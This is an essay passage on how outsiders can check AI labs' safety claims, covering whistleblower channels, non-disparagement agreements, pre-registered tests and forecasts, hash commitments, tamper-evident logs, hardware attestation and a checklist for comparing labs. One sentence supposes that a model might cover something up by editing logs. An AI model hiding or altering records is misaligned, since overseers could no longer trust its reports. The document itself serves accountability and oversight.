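Anthropic's policy lets staff report possible breaches anonymously or by name. They can choose between at least two recipients, including an executive who doesn't report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint is about that officer, the recipients must include a board member. The company promises to investigate promptly, protect the person who made the report from retaliation and tell the board about reports every quarter. If a report proves correct and involves a serious safety risk, the company must notify the board promptly, but it only "may" tell the public.

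California law requires large developers to offer an anonymous reporting channel to employees who work on the most serious risks, so outsiders should give a lab credit only for what it adds. Anthropic goes further by opening its channel to all staff. But the channel covers breaches of the company's policy, and an employee may think something is dangerous even though nobody has broken a rule.

Staff can't warn the public if their contracts forbid criticism. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had required departing employees to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. The agreements also barred people from mentioning that they existed, so an outsider who heard no criticism from former staff could not tell whether they had no complaints or had agreed not to voice them. OpenAI dropped the practice after the report.

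Anthropic says it will not use non-disparagement terms in a way that could discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. Any agreement with such a clause must leave the employee free to raise those concerns and to say that the clause exists. The promise is well drafted, but it doesn't release anyone from confidentiality. A former employee could presumably say that a risk report was too optimistic, but not quote the redacted figure that proved it.

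Protections like these are good signals because a dishonest lab risks much more by offering them than an honest one does. Anyone can also check them easily by asking former employees what they signed. What happens in practice is better evidence than the written terms. While leading alignment science at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger publicly agreed that the company was gambling with people's lives, which suggests that at least senior staff there feel able to speak openly.

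A lab could go further and publish how many internal reports it received each year and how many proved correct. Readers should not take a count of zero as good news, for the same reason they should not trust a clean incident record.

### Tests and forecasts fixed in advance

The Carnegie Endowment (2024) calls the promises in safety frameworks "if-then commitments", because a dangerous capability triggers stronger protections. But a framework usually lets the developer decide, after seeing the results, whether the condition has been met.

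A lab can reduce that freedom by registering its tests before it runs them. It publishes the questions or a description of them, how hard the testers will try, the score that would cause concern, and what it would do if a model reached that score. Medical journals have required researchers to register clinical trials in advance since 2005, because drug companies could otherwise run several trials and publish only the flattering ones.

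The same trick would work for an AI lab. Suppose a dangerous model has a 20 per cent chance of passing any one safety test by luck. A lab that runs ten independent tests has about an 89 per cent chance of getting at least one pass it can publish (1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89). If it has to say beforehand which one test it will publish, the chance stays at 20 per cent.

Labs already do some of this, but outsiders can seldom confirm the order of events. OpenAI sets its warning scores before it tests a model but publishes them in the system card beside the results. Anthropic would expect a model that could replace its researchers to score 85 per cent on CoBench, and it likewise published that figure in the same report as the scores. Now that the figure is public, it works as a registered test for every later model, and readers should be suspicious if Anthropic raises it just as a model approaches it.

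Forecasts can show whether a lab understands what it is building. A lab could publish the score it expects its next model to get on each main test, with a range it is 80 per cent sure will contain the score. If it made 20 forecasts, about 16 of the scores should fall inside their ranges. If its scores keep falling outside the ranges, the lab may still be honest, but its assurances about models it hasn't finished deserve less weight.

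Registration costs little money, but a lab that registers might have to act on a bad result in public, which a careless lab would want to avoid. The main practical difficulty is that test questions lose their value if they leak into training data or if developers prepare a model for them.

### What cryptography and hardware can prove

A cryptographic commitment lets a lab fix a test in advance without revealing the questions. The lab runs the test document through a calculation called a hash function, which produces a digital fingerprint, and publishes the fingerprint. When the lab later releases the document, anyone can repeat the calculation and check that the fingerprints match. A lab could use the same method for withheld findings about cryptography.

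The lab should also add a long random number to the document before hashing it, and reveal that number at the end. Otherwise outsiders could guess short secrets. If Anthropic had committed to its private estimate of its research speed-up, 1.97, by hashing only that figure, anyone could have hashed every figure from 1.00 to 3.00 and found the match within a second.

A commitment proves that a document existed by a certain date and hasn't changed since, but not that it is true. A dishonest lab could commit to two opposite forecasts and later reveal only the one that came true, so labs need to list all their commitments in one public place, with a date for opening each. The method also depends on nobody breaking the hash function, which is less certain now that AI models are finding weaknesses in cryptography.

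Logs may be the best use for this technique. If a lab published one hash each day covering all its records of training and internal use, an auditor who arrived a year later could tell whether anyone had edited them since. This would make it much harder for a manager or a model to cover something up later, though it would not expose records that were false when the lab made them. Security researchers have long used commitments to prove that they knew of a flaw before they described it, but no frontier lab appears to rest its main safety claims on commitments.

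Hardware attestation lets an outsider check which software a computer is running. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the computer's chip. When the computer starts a program, the chip hashes the software and signs the result with that key. The outsider checks the signature against the manufacturer's public records and compares the hash with the hash of the software the lab said it would run.

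In principle, a lab could use attestation to show that the model it sells is the one an auditor tested, or that every request on a machine passed through a particular filter. The outsider still has to trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that nobody has tampered with the chip. Attestation also can't show that the filter works, or that the lab has no other machines running without it. To rule out hidden work, inspectors would need to account for all of the lab's chips.

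Google's Private AI Compute, announced in November 2025, uses attestation to let a customer's device check the cloud system before sending it private data. This supports a claim about privacy, but no lab seems to offer the public similar proof that its safety filters are running. Anthropic's prototype for checking which weights produced an output addresses a related problem inside the company. Brundage and colleagues reserve hardware checks for their highest level of assurance.

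They also argue that publishing more could never be enough to show outsiders how far to trust a lab, because many of the relevant details are rightly confidential and take an expert to interpret. Cryptography helps with confidentiality but doesn't help readers interpret the details. A reader who knows that a risk report is unaltered may still need someone else to judge whether its argument is any good.

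### A checklist for comparing two labs

An outsider can ask both labs the same questions about the same period, and should mark an answer as unknown rather than give the more familiar company the benefit of the doubt.

1. **What has the lab done that a careless lab would have avoided?** Ignore anything the law requires or every competitor also does.
2. **Who made the decision, and what did it cost?** A delay that a government requested is weak evidence, and so is one that cost a rich company a few weeks of sales.
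3. **How would anyone know about an incident?** Before comparing numbers, find out how widely each lab searched and whether the lab or a victim noticed first.
4. **What has it published that it would rather have kept quiet?** Look for missed warnings and corrected ratings, and for whether they appeared before a journalist or a victim forced the matter.
5. **Who can stop a launch?** Check whether those people depend on the company for money, who can remove them, and whether they have ever used the power.
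6. **Can staff criticise the lab and keep their shares?** Ask former employees what they signed, and look for current ones who have disagreed in public.
7. **Which result would change its plans?** Give more credit if the lab named the test and the score before it had the result.
8. **Could it go back on all this unnoticed?** Prefer the lab whose retreat would show up in a public filing, a broken deadline or an auditor's report.
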